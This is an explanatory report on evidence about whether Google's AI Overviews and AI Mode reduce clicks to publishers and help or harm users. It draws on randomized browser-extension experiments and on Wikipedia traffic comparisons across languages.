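# Evidence on whether AI-generated answers in search engines harm publishers and users

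## How AI answers in search work and how they could do harm

For most of their history, search engines answered a query with a ranked list of links. The largest ones now also show a short answer above the links, which a language model writes from web pages the engine has just retrieved. Google's version, the AI Overview, includes links to its sources and appears on the ordinary results page for some searches. It is by far the biggest example. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) puts Google's share of the global search market at about 90 percent, and *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) puts the feature's audience at over 2 billion people a month.

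AI answers in search could harm both publishers and users. Publishers, which here include anyone who runs a website that people reach through search, could lose visits, and with them advertising income and subscribers. Users could receive answers that are wrong or that they have no good way to check. These harms are not inevitable, since a summary with links might lead people to pages they would never have found, and users benefit from getting a correct answer in a few seconds. The outcome depends largely on when the summaries appear, where their text comes from and what readers do next.

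### From query to answer

Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that it shows an overview only when the summary adds something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the summary's quality. It tries to withhold overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and may withhold them on breaking news. It also limits them on subjects with little reliable material on the web, which it calls "data voids". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that Google does not publish its thresholds. Outsiders therefore have to work out the rule by running queries and counting how often overviews appear.

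The text starts from ordinary search results. Google described this stage in a November 2026 document for website owners, which is quoted at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026). The system examines the ranked results for relevance and passes snippets, short extracts from the pages, to the model. The model may also run related searches, a technique called query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide to the feature, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A page can be used only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it, and the site's owner has not used the opt-out setting that Google introduced in 2026.

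A customized version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the summary from the retrieved material. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google bases its case for the accuracy of overviews on grounding, because a model that works from good pages is less likely to make things up. But the model can still misread a page or miss its context, as Google concedes, and it can accurately repeat a page that is itself wrong.

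Google says the model synthesizes a response and then links to pages that support it. The system can choose these pages wrongly, so a linked page may not support the statement it is cited for. The cited pages overlap only partly with the organic results, the unpaid links that Google ranks below the overview. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the domains cited in overviews appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query, and they infer that overviews draw on a separate pool of sources. Fan-out would explain at least part of the gap more simply, since a page that ranks well in a related search about herbicides can be cited in an answer about weeds. A high rank doesn't guarantee a citation either. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) analysed an archive of results pages in which overviews cited the sites in the top ten organic positions 44 percent of the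 time.

The finished overview sits above the organic results, with longer ones folded behind a "Show more" button. Its links appear as small icons in the text, grouped cards or carousels, and Google keeps rearranging them. In October 2026, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google was moving links up within the answer. But a month later, *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reported data showing that the first link in the text fell in the top third of the answer about half the time, down from more than three quarters a few months before. An estimate of how much an overview reduces clicks therefore applies only to the layout in use at the time. Google also sells advertising above and below the overview and, in a dozen countries, inside it.

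These answers are "real-time" in the sense that all of this happens between the query and the page loading. Google's systems run automated checks before a response appears, and human reviewers help evaluate quality afterwards, but no editor reads the text before the user does. Users don't have to ask for an overview. Google describes overviews on its help page as a core feature that people cannot turn off, although users can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links. Google also warns on that page that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

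### AI Mode and Bing

AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search page, where a generated answer replaces the list of links. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an opt-in experiment for paying subscribers. AI Mode and AI Overviews differ in how much they build on older search. A Google representative quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* described an overview as a normal search plus a few fan-out queries, with a summary added on top of the existing ranking system. AI Mode handles longer queries and keeps context between questions. It also answers a far larger share of the queries it receives, though Google designed it to fall back on links when confidence in an answer is low.

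AI Overviews and AI Mode can give different text and links for the same question because they may use different models. Google also warns that small changes in wording may change AI Mode's response, as with "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?". On phones, a user who expands an overview can ask a follow-up question, which continues the conversation in AI Mode. AI Mode looks worse for publishers because it doesn't show a list of organic results alongside the answer, but most of the research so far concerns overviews.

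Microsoft has added answers from its assistant, Copilot, to its search engine, Bing. They work on a similar principle but reach far fewer people. Because Google holds nine tenths of the market, even a large effect on Bing's users would affect few visits across the web as a whole.

### The rollout

Google first tested the feature in May 2023, only with volunteers, under the name Search Generative Experience. It made the feature part of the default results page for US users in May 2024 and began adding other countries that August. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran searches from 243 countries and found overviews in seven of them in 2024: the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil. When they repeated the searches in 2025, they found overviews in 229 countries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan date the start of the default rollout in the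 European Union to early 2025.

Lellouche (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews* that France got Overviews and AI Mode late, on 22 July 2026, and press publishers complained that Google had not consulted them. By late 2026, Overviews covered more than 200 countries and territories. The uneven rollout has been useful to researchers because a country that did not yet have Overviews shows how traffic might have moved without them.

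### Why measured trigger rates differ

The trigger rate is the share of searches that show an AI Overview. Published figures for it vary very widely.

| Searches counted | Date | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| A US panel's Google searches (Pew Research Center) | March 2025 | 18% |
| US searches, Similarweb's figures, cited by Liu | mid-2025; mid-2026 | 15%; 43% |
| Volunteers' desktop searches | early 2026 | about 42% |
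| Trending US queries, run by Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| A fixed list of queries run for the US by Aral and colleagues | 2024; 2025 | 42%; 67% |

The first three rows cover searches that people actually made, and their figures agree fairly well when compared by date, at 15 to 18 percent in the first half of 2025 and 42 or 43 percent a year later. The other two rows cover lists of queries that researchers ran themselves, so their results depend heavily on which queries were on the list.

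Xu and colleagues took 55,393 queries from Google Trends, a public record of popular and rising searches, and ran them through an automated browser with no search history. Few trending searches are questions, and many concern current events, where Google is cautious about showing overviews. Overviews appeared on 64.7 percent of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5 percent of the rest. The overall rate was 13.7 percent, which implies that questions made up about 8 percent of the sample. If half the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have produced an overall rate of 37 percent.

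The list that Aral and colleagues used is skewed in the opposite direction. It includes a collection of natural-language questions, which helps to explain why their rates are so high. They ran identical queries in both years, so the rise from 42 to 67 percent in the United States reflects changes at Google, not changes in how people search. The shift was abrupt on some topics. Overviews answered 1 percent of queries about Covid in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025. Aral and colleagues connect that jump to the change of US administration, but they cannot establish the cause from their data.

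The share of real searches that show an AI answer is the relevant rate for estimating effects on publishers. By mid-2026, it was a little over 40 percent in the United States.

### Counting the visits

A visit that reaches a website through a link on another site is a referral. The number of referrals that a search engine sends follows from a simple identity:

*visits sent = number of searches × clicks per search*

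Clicks here are clicks to outside websites. Since overviews appear on only some searches, it helps to split the total:

*visits sent = (searches without an overview × clicks per such search) + (searches with an overview × clicks per such search)*

Suppose 1,000 searches would yield 500 clicks, spread evenly, without overviews. If overviews appear on 43 percent of those searches and cut clicks on them by 40 percent, roughly the effect Liu reports from two randomized experiments, those 430 searches yield 129 clicks instead of 215. The other 570 still yield 285, so the total falls from 500 to 414, or by about 17 percent. In early 2025, when overviews appeared on 18 percent of searches, the same effect would have cut the total by about 7 percent.

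A drop of 40 percent and a drop of 17 percent can thus describe the same event. The larger number is the effect per affected search, and the smaller is the change over all searches. People often confuse the two in public arguments about overviews. Comparing searches that show an overview with searches that do not can also mislead, because overviews appear mostly on questions, and a question that a short text can settle might have produced few clicks anyway. A sound estimate compares the same searches, or very similar ones, with and without the overview.

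The identity also adds all websites together. One site can lose heavily while another, which the overviews happen to cite often, gains.

### Substitution or complementarity

Publishers mostly argue that overviews substitute for their pages, because a user who has read the summary has no reason to visit. Google argues that overviews complement those pages by bringing visits to the sites they draw on. In the identity, substitution lowers the clicks per affected search. Complementarity could raise them, if the source links attract people, or it could raise the number of searches. Google (2025) emphasizes the second effect, telling site owners that people with access to AI answers search more often and ask new and more complex questions. In the example above, if average clicks per search stayed at the reduced level, people would have to make 21 percent more searches to bring the total back to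 500 clicks.

Google also says that clicks from pages with overviews are of higher quality because those visitors tend to spend longer on the site, but it published no figures with this claim in its 2025 account. Even if the pattern is real, it fits either hypothesis. If summaries replace visits for quick lookups, the remaining visits will be longer on average even if no site gains readers.

Economists studied a similar dispute before generative search existed. News aggregators such as Google News collect headlines and extracts from many outlets, and publishers accused them of living off other people's work. But publishers mostly lost traffic when an aggregator closed or dropped content, whereas they should have gained it if aggregators mainly replaced visits. Traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain, and when Google News stopped carrying stories from the Associated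 Press, a news agency, other publishers lost traffic too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review this work and conclude that it largely supports the view that aggregators complement publishers' sites rather than replace them. Liu adds a German case, in which news sites lost visits after Google stopped showing extracts from publishers that had withheld consent.

These findings give Google's position some support, but they apply poorly to AI overviews. A reader who sees a headline and a line of text must click to get the story, whereas an overview can answer the whole request on the results page. The aggregator studies show that a good index of other people's content can enlarge the audience for that content, but they don't show what happens when the index provides the content itself, which has to be measured directly.

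When a reader relies on an AI overview instead of visiting a publisher's page, the publisher often loses money, because display ads earn nothing without a visit. Xu and colleagues found such ads on at least half of the pages that overviews cited.

### How users could be harmed

AI summaries can harm publishers even when they are good. A flawless summary may well be the most effective substitute for visiting a publisher's site, because it leaves the reader with nothing more to look up. Improving accuracy could therefore help users while further reducing visits to publishers.

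The most obvious danger to users is a false answer. Acting on one does the most damage in health, money and law, and Google says it holds overviews on such topics to a higher standard of sourcing.

Readers also cannot always check an answer against the pages it cites. Xu and colleagues judged 11 percent of the claims in their sample to be unsupported, meaning that the cited pages either did not address the claim or contradicted it. A claim may be true or false whether or not its sources support it.

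A wrong summary does far more harm if the reader believes it and stops there than if the reader doubts it and searches for another minute. A reader who doesn't click through to the publisher's site also misses a chance to notice the mistake, so the same lost click can harm both publisher and user.

The slowest possible harm is a decline in the supply of information. Overviews depend on pages whose writers usually expect visitors. If visits fall far enough, some of those people will write less, and later summaries will have less to draw on. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this as a potential feedback loop. Establishing it requires evidence that lost clicks reduce income and that lost income reduces publishing, and an experiment that lasts a few weeks can test only the first of these links.

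## Experiments that hid AI Overviews from some users

The most direct way to test whether AI Overviews reduce visits to websites is to hide them from randomly chosen users and compare their clicks with those of users who still see them. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a large difference in clicks should come from the overviews. Two academic teams ran such experiments in 2026. Both found that people click through to websites considerably less when Google's AI features are on, and neither found that the features made users happier with their searches.

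Agarwal and Sen (2026) reported the first experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* in April and revised their results in June. In an interview for Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal described most earlier attempts to measure the effect as correlational. Some had compared traffic before and after overviews arrived, a method that can't separate the effect of overviews from that of anything else that changed in the meantime.

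### How Agarwal and Sen hid the overviews

The researchers recruited people in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and they had to use their computer for more than filling in surveys. They each installed a Chrome extension, which can record browsing and alter pages as they load. The extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing, and only people who had visited Google at least ten times, opened at least 25 different websites and been active on at least ten days could take part. Those who kept the extension installed for two weeks earned a bonus.

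*AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan that Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered the day before recruitment began, set a target of about 1,500 participants, but 1,065 took part. The shortfall barely weakens the main result, because Agarwal and Sen had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

The extension randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

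In a survey at the end of the experiment, more than 95 percent of people in both the control group and the group without overviews said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who weren't sure and found that nobody had guessed correctly. This is reassuring because people who know what researchers have removed may change how they click.

The extension also recorded when Google had tried to show an overview, even if the participant never saw it. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare searches that triggered an overview in the control group with searches that would have shown one in the other group. The two groups made 70,132 searches in total, and about 42 percent triggered an overview. The extension changed nothing on the rest, so the groups should have clicked about equally often on those searches. They serve as a placebo test, because a clear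 difference would have meant that something other than the overviews made the groups differ.

### What happened to clicks

The April draft gives these averages:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
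| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites from 0.61 to 0.38 per affected search, or by 38 percent. They raised the share of zero-click searches by 18 percentage points, an increase of a third. The small differences between the groups on the placebo searches could be due to chance.

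The count of outside clicks excludes ads but includes clicks on every other link to another website, anywhere on the page, so it already includes visits from the overviews' own source links. In an article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen report that those links received only about 8 percent of all clicks in their data. On searches where overviews appear, the visits they replace therefore far outnumber any extra visits their links bring.

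The table also indicates that simply comparing searches that showed an overview with searches that did not would have come close to the right answer. In the control group, searches with an overview produced 0.38 clicks each, 40 percent fewer than the 0.63 on searches without one. The two kinds of search were similar to begin with. When overviews were hidden, the affected searches produced 0.61 clicks each, not much below the 0.66 on the others. That similarity may be luck, because it depends on which searches Google picks for overviews, and Google can change that at any time.

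Clicks on ads didn't change, though the estimate is rough because people rarely click on ads. If the estimate holds, overviews reduce clicks on unpaid results but not Google's income from ad clicks on the same page.

Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80 percent of overviews. In those searches, the overview cut clicks to outside sites by almost half, from 0.60 per search to 0.32. The first organic result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12. When something else came above the overview, such as an organic result or a video, hiding the overview made almost no difference (0.68 clicks per search against 0.69).

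Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators should pay attention to where overviews appear on the page, but they also warn that Google chose the positions and their experiment did not vary them. Google may put overviews lower on searches where people already want a particular website and would ignore a summary wherever it appeared. To find out whether moving overviews down would give websites their clicks back, an experiment would have to vary the position of the same overview at random.

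The effect held across most groups, with no clear differences by gender, race or trust in AI. It was larger among participants over 37. Hiding overviews added about 0.32 clicks per affected search for them, compared with 0.18 for younger participants. The effect was also larger among people who felt comfortable using AI tools. Agarwal and Sen think these users get more out of an overview, so they have less need to visit a page. If they are right, the effect could grow as more people get used to AI.

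The June revision barely changed the main results. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reported that when an overview appeared, clicks to outside sites fell 39.8 percent and zero-click searches rose 34.5 percent, while clicks on ads were still flat.

### From affected searches to all searches

The fall of 38 percent is the effect per affected search. The experiment's own averages also give the smaller change over all searches. Suppose overviews appear on 43 percent of searches, as they did in the control group, and the other 57 percent yield 0.63 clicks each. The average over all searches is then

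*with overviews: 0.43 × 0.38 + 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.52 clicks per search*

*without overviews: 0.43 × 0.61 + 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.62 clicks per search*

Organic clicks therefore fall by about 16 percent, or closer to 17 percent using the June estimate of a 39.8 percent drop per affected search.

Agarwal and Sen also measured the average over all searches directly and found 0.52 clicks with overviews and 0.64 without, a difference of 19 percent. This is higher than the figure calculated above because it includes a chance difference between the groups: the group without overviews clicked slightly more even on searches where the extension did nothing.

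The overall loss depends heavily on the trigger rate. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, it grows like this:

| Share of searches with an overview | Fall in organic clicks over all searches |
|---|---|
| 15% | 6% |
| 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 100% | 38% |

For every ten percentage points of trigger rate, websites lost a little under 4 percent of their clicks from Google. The first two rows roughly match US trigger rates in mid-2025 and mid-2026, so Google could have nearly tripled the overall effect in a year just by showing overviews on more searches. The lower rows are less certain because they assume that people would respond to overviews on new kinds of searches as they do on current ones. But someone who searches for a bank's name to reach its login page will probably click the link whatever overview appears above it.

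The calculation also assumes that AI answers don't change how many searches people make, although Google argues that they lead people to search more. This experiment found no clear evidence of an increase. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group averaged 98 searches each and the group without overviews averaged about five fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

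However, this estimate is much less precise than the one for clicks. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more when overviews are hidden. Overviews would have to increase searches by 19 percent to cancel a 16 percent loss, and the interval includes an increase that large. So the experiment found no sign of an offset, but the search count alone cannot rule one out.

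Total clicks per person are a better guide, because they combine both effects. People who saw overviews made about 51 clicks to outside sites in two weeks, roughly 15 percent fewer than the 60 or so made by people who did not see them. This is close to the estimate that ignores search volume. Most of the gap comes from the affected searches, where hiding overviews added 7.6 clicks per person, far more than chance would explain.

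### Whether the lost clicks were worth less

Google also argues, in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, that the remaining clicks are better. If AI Overviews mainly remove visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, a fall in clicks overstates what websites lose.

In June, Agarwal and Sen added results on the quality of clicks, which they had planned from the start to examine. The extension could track what participants did after clicking on a result. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reported no measurable difference between the groups in bounce rate (the share of visitors who leave a site almost at once), time spent on the site, or how often they returned to the search page. Indian School of Business' *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* concludes that more valuable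 visits do not make up for the decline in traffic.

The result also reveals something about the visits that never happened. The clicks of the group without overviews are a mixture. Some would have happened anyway, and the rest are clicks that an overview would have prevented. Using the April averages,

*average quality with overviews hidden = (0.38 × quality of the clicks that survive + 0.23 × quality of the clicks that overviews remove) ÷ 0.61*

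If the remaining visits lasted two minutes and the lost ones would have lasted ten seconds, average time on site would be 120 seconds in the control group and about 79 seconds in the group without overviews. That gap should be easy to see, but the averages were about equal, so the lost visits were probably much like the ones that remained.

This reasoning assumes that reading an overview doesn't change how people behave on the pages they still visit, but it might. An overview could send people to more suitable pages while also removing some of the best visits, and the two effects could cancel out. That would be a coincidence, though, and the simpler explanation is that overviews remove ordinary visits.

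The test also used time on site and bounce rates, which are standard measures of interest, but publishers care more about whether visitors subscribe, register or return, and shops care about whether they buy. Google's claim could also be true for some types of site even if it is wrong on average. Still, Google made a general claim about quality, and the only randomized test of it so far found no evidence for it.

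### What users gained or lost

Overviews could be worth having even if they reduce visits to websites. If people find answers faster and like the result, some of the lost visits are ones they no longer need to make. More than 90 percent of participants responded to the final survey, which used five-point scales to measure their overall satisfaction with Google Search, their rating of the information's quality and how easy they found it to locate. They had already received their bonus and knew that their answers would not affect it.

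The control group and the group without overviews gave nearly identical average ratings, 4.0 or 4.1 on all three questions. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from publishers "without delivering measurable improvements in user experience", at least in the respects their survey covered.

In the survey, people who had gone without overviews for two weeks rated Google as highly as people who still had them. Radsch (2026) quotes this finding accurately in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, but the headline above the article overstates it by claiming that overviews give users "nothing".

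The survey questions could clearly detect a change that people dislike, since the AI Mode group's ratings on them averaged between 2.9 and 3.2. But the questions may be too blunt to detect a milder change. Most participants have used Google for years, so their opinion of it rests on far more than the last two weeks. Removing AI Overviews from about four in ten of their searches might not shift that opinion by even a tenth of a point, whether or not the overviews were useful.

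It is harder to interpret the finding that hardly anyone noticed the change. It makes the comparison more trustworthy, because participants weren't complaining about a feature they knew they had lost. It also suggests that few of them relied heavily on overviews, since anyone who did would surely have noticed that the overviews were missing. But people who haven't noticed a change can't report how much it harms them, and small harms are easy to overlook.

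Overviews may save each user only a little time. Hiding them led to 7.6 more website visits per person in two weeks. If each of those visits took a minute longer than reading the overview, participants lost about half a minute a day, which is probably too little to make them rate Google lower. But half a minute saved for each of the 2 billion people who see overviews each month would add up to a very large amount of time. The minute is only an assumption, and the true figure could be zero or even negative, since people also spend time reading overviews that don't answer their question.

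The experiment also did not test whether people ended up with correct answers. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, because readers may be content with a wrong answer, whether it came from a summary or from the first link they clicked. To measure the benefit properly, researchers could give both groups questions with known answers, time them and mark the results. They could also tell people about the feature and ask how much money they would want for giving it up for a month. These results could show a gain or a loss for users that the survey missed.

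The evidence so far suggests that AI Overviews do not make ordinary searching noticeably better for the people who see them. This weakens the argument that large benefits to users justify the harm to publishers, but it does not rule out smaller benefits.

### The group that Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode

Every search took the 295 people in the third group to AI Mode, even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website. Many removed the extension before the two weeks ended. Others installed another extension that forces Google to show a plain page of links, and Agarwal and Sen counted them as dropouts from the first search on which they used it.

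Those who remained clicked through to websites much less. Across all searches, they made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 in the group without overviews. Seventy percent of their searches led to no outside click, compared with 60 and 50 percent in the other two groups. These figures may overstate how often AI Mode users click, because Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as a single search and added together all its clicks, even though a conversation can contain several questions.

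The dropouts make this comparison much weaker than the one for overviews, and Agarwal and Sen present it as exploratory. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but it can't keep them alike when people leave one group faster than another. The ratings from the AI Mode group are probably too high, because those who disliked it most had the strongest reason to quit. The dropouts could also make AI Mode look worse for clicks than it is, because people who wanted links may have left first, leaving those who click less anyway.

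The design also forced people to use AI Mode, which is normally optional. Someone who chooses it for a long question about planning a trip may be satisfied with it and still hate being sent there to check a football score. The low ratings are therefore little evidence of how people feel about AI Mode as an option, though they would be much more relevant if Google made it the default.

### A second experiment with similar results

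Wang, Gleason, Bart and colleagues published the second randomized experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, in August 2026. They too registered their plan in advance, and they studied 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. One version of Google had neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode, and another had AI Mode but not AI Overviews.

Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research* that removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. Offering only AI Mode lowered that share by 18.8 points and reduced clicks to news sites, Wikipedia and Reddit.

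Wang and colleagues' figure of 8.8 points is close to Agarwal and Sen's result, provided that it covers all searches and not only those with an overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which used a separate sample, 40 percent of all searches led to an outside click in the control group and 50 percent in the group without overviews, a gain of 10 points. Liu also reads the two experiments as agreeing that the effect per affected search is about 40 percent. However, Wang and colleagues removed AI Mode as well as overviews, so the removal of AI Mode may account for some of the 8.8 points.

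The two experiments differ more on AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen's figures imply a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of searches with an outside click, a little over half of what Wang and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from counting a whole conversation as one search, which makes each "search" more likely to contain a click. The pattern of dropouts could also explain some of it. The experiments agree that AI Mode sends websites fewer visits than a results page with overviews, which sends fewer than a results page without them.

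Both teams also found that people disliked having only AI Mode. According to Lazuk, it lowered participants' trust and satisfaction and made them feel less in control of their searches. They complained that it showed too few sources and made it hard to reach specific websites. Their behavior was consistent with these complaints, as use of other search engines, such as Bing and DuckDuckGo, rose by 11.2 percentage points.

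Some results also bear on whether AI answers make people search more. In AI Mode, participants spent longer on each search session but had fewer sessions. They did not make more searches per session or phrase more of them as questions. Again, these people had not chosen AI Mode, and habits may take longer to change than an experiment allows. But if the feature itself made people more curious, some sign of it might have appeared in these results.

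### How far the results reach

Agarwal and Sen studied only people using Chrome on desktop computers. On a phone, an overview takes up more of the screen and pushes the first organic result further down, which could make the effect larger. People on phones may also be looking for quicker answers. This experiment can't show how much either difference matters.

The participants were not typical users. They belonged to a panel that does online studies for money, had agreed to let researchers record their browsing, and had passed a test for being active online. The effect was similar across most of the subgroups that Agarwal and Sen examined, which makes it less likely that an unusual sample produced it. But everyone in the sample was in the United States, and the effect may be larger or smaller among people who search less.

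The experiment measures how many clicks websites lose when Google shows an overview instead of leaving the space empty. The loss is probably smaller when compared with what Google would show if it dropped overviews. Before overviews, Google already answered some queries on the results page with featured snippets, short extracts from a single website, and Agarwal told Mobile Dev Memo that the dispute over keeping users on Google's pages goes back to features like these. Without overviews, Google might show more snippets, and some of the lost clicks would not return.

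Averages over all websites also don't show which sites lose traffic. A 16 percent fall in organic clicks could mean a small loss for almost every site or a ruinous one for sites that depend on traffic from simple factual questions. Participants made only a few dozen clicks each, spread in total over thousands of websites, so an experiment of this size provides little evidence about any particular publisher.

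The experiments are least informative about long-run effects. Google has rearranged the links in its overviews since January 2026, and publishers may respond to lower traffic by cutting staff, charging readers or leaving the AI features altogether. Comparing users who saw overviews with users who did not over the same fortnight would not capture these changes. If overviews have already led some websites to publish less, the web is slightly poorer for both groups, so the comparison would not measure that loss either.

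## Wikipedia and Reddit after the US launch

Wikipedia and Reddit are among the few large sites with enough public data for outsiders to estimate the effects of AI answers in search. Wikipedia probably lost about 5 percent of its visits from search in the months after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, while commenting on Reddit may have increased. Both findings rely on comparisons with readers or communities that the launch did not reach, because neither comes from a randomized experiment.

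### Comparing Wikipedia across languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use the gap between the US launch in May 2024 and the European launch in 2025 as a natural experiment. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that had no overviews in 2024. The editions also cover many of the same subjects, so comparing them cancels out changes in interest that happen everywhere. If interest in photosynthesis rises everywhere, for example, visits to the English and German articles on it should both rise.

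The outcome is the number of visits that reach each article directly from a search engine, counted monthly from December 2023 to December 2024. The method is difference-in-differences: the change in English visits after the launch, compared with the change in German or French visits over the same months. In symbols,

*expected visits to article i in language l in month m = exp(α<sub>il</sub> + δ<sub>m</sub> + β × English<sub>l</sub> × Post<sub>m</sub>)*

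The term α captures how popular each article usually is in each language, and δ captures anything that affects traffic to both editions in a given month. *English* equals 1 for the English edition and 0 for the other one. *Post* equals 1 from May 2024 onward and 0 before. The coefficient β measures how much more English traffic changed after the launch than traffic to the other edition. Because the terms are in an exponent, their effects multiply, and exp(β) − 1 gives the proportional change.

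Compared with German articles, β is −0.0561. Since exp(−0.0561) is about 0.9455, English articles received 5.45 percent fewer search visits than they would have if they had followed the German ones. Compared with French articles, β is −0.0494, or 4.82 percent fewer visits.

English articles in the samples received about 1.85 billion search visits a month after the launch. That total already reflects the loss, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate what it would have been without that loss. Using the average of the two coefficients, they put the loss at 1.85 billion × (exp(0.0527) − 1), or about 100 million visits a month. The figure excludes any further articles the missing visitors would have clicked through to.

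### Why an earlier draft reported 15 percent

A February 2026 draft estimated the decline at about 15 percent, but the estimate was about 5 percent in the October 2026 version. Other researchers cited the 15 percent figure. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, contrast it with their own results for Reddit.

Much of the study changed between versions. The February draft counted all daily page views, whether or not they came from search. It compared 52,262 English articles with their versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Its data ran from 22 March 2024, when Google began testing overviews on some US searches, to mid-August, just before overviews reached India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil.

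The most important change was probably in the arithmetic. The main model in February measured the effect in views per article, not in percentages. The draft's own averages, with the four comparison languages pooled by number of articles, show how much that matters:

| Daily views per article | Before | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
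| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

English articles kept 83.4 percent of their views and non-English articles kept 86.5 percent, so English did only about 3.6 percent worse. Subtracting one fall in daily views from the other gives a larger effect of 221 lost views, or 15 percent of the English average. But this assumes that, without overviews, an English article with 1,458 daily views would have lost the same 21 views as a non-English one with 153. It is more natural to expect both to fall by the same percentage.

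Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had also run a proportional model in February, as a robustness check, and it showed a fall of 3.5 percent. They preferred the additive model partly because publishers earn money per view. The October version makes the proportional model the main one. The estimated fall therefore shrank from 15 to 5 percent mostly because the comparison improved, and the 15 percent figure is now out of date. The February proportional estimate is also reasonably close to the new one. Search accounts for 70 to 80 percent of Wikipedia's inbound traffic, according to industry estimates, so a 5 percent fall in search visits would reduce its total visits by roughly 4 percent.

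The February draft also reported larger losses for articles on culture (about 20 percent) than for articles on science and technology (about 7 percent). A short summary would plausibly satisfy someone curious about a celebrity more often than someone trying to understand a theorem. But these figures also came from the additive approach, so they are weak evidence for the size of the gap.

Raw traffic totals are even harder to interpret. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported falling page views by human readers in an October 2025 post by Miller, *New user trends on Wikipedia*, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. Such a fall is bad for Wikipedia whatever the reason, but the totals don't show what caused it. In the February sample, average views of Hindi articles fell 38 percent between the two periods, even though India had no overviews in either.

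### Whether English traffic would have fallen anyway

The 5 percent estimate is right only if English search traffic would have moved in step with German and French traffic without the launch. That can't be observed, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan assess it indirectly. They test whether the gap between languages was already changing before May 2024. They also calculate how far the languages would have had to drift apart anyway after the launch, relative to the largest departure before it, for the result to disappear. They then extend any earlier drift past May and check whether English traffic fell below that line.

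They also ran these checks on a comparison with Japanese, which covered 315,054 articles and ended in July 2024, before overviews reached Japan. English had been drifting down relative to Japanese by only 0.2 percent a month before the launch, which could easily be chance. The result held even if the two languages' trends diverged after the launch by up to half as much as their largest divergence before it. Adjusting for the earlier drift reduced the estimate by only about one percentage point.

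The comparison with Japanese gave an estimated fall of 16.5 percent, three times the German and French estimates. If overviews caused the whole decline in each case, the comparison language shouldn't matter this much. The Japanese comparison covers only the first three months after the launch, when fewer English readers had overviews, so its estimate should be smaller, if anything.

Seasons may explain part of the difference. The data cover 13 months, and December is the only month that appears both before and after the launch. American schools and colleges finish in May and June, while Japanese schools continue into July. If students make up much of Wikipedia's search traffic, traffic to the English edition would fall relative to the Japanese edition in those months every year, and a check on December to April would not detect it. The German and French comparisons run through the autumn,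 so they depend less on the summer, but they can't rule out seasonal effects either. Data from the same months in earlier years would help to test this explanation.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Padilla and colleagues in which people who adopted a chatbot made roughly 20 percent fewer searches. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than German and French speakers during 2024, some of the 5 percent is due to chatbots.

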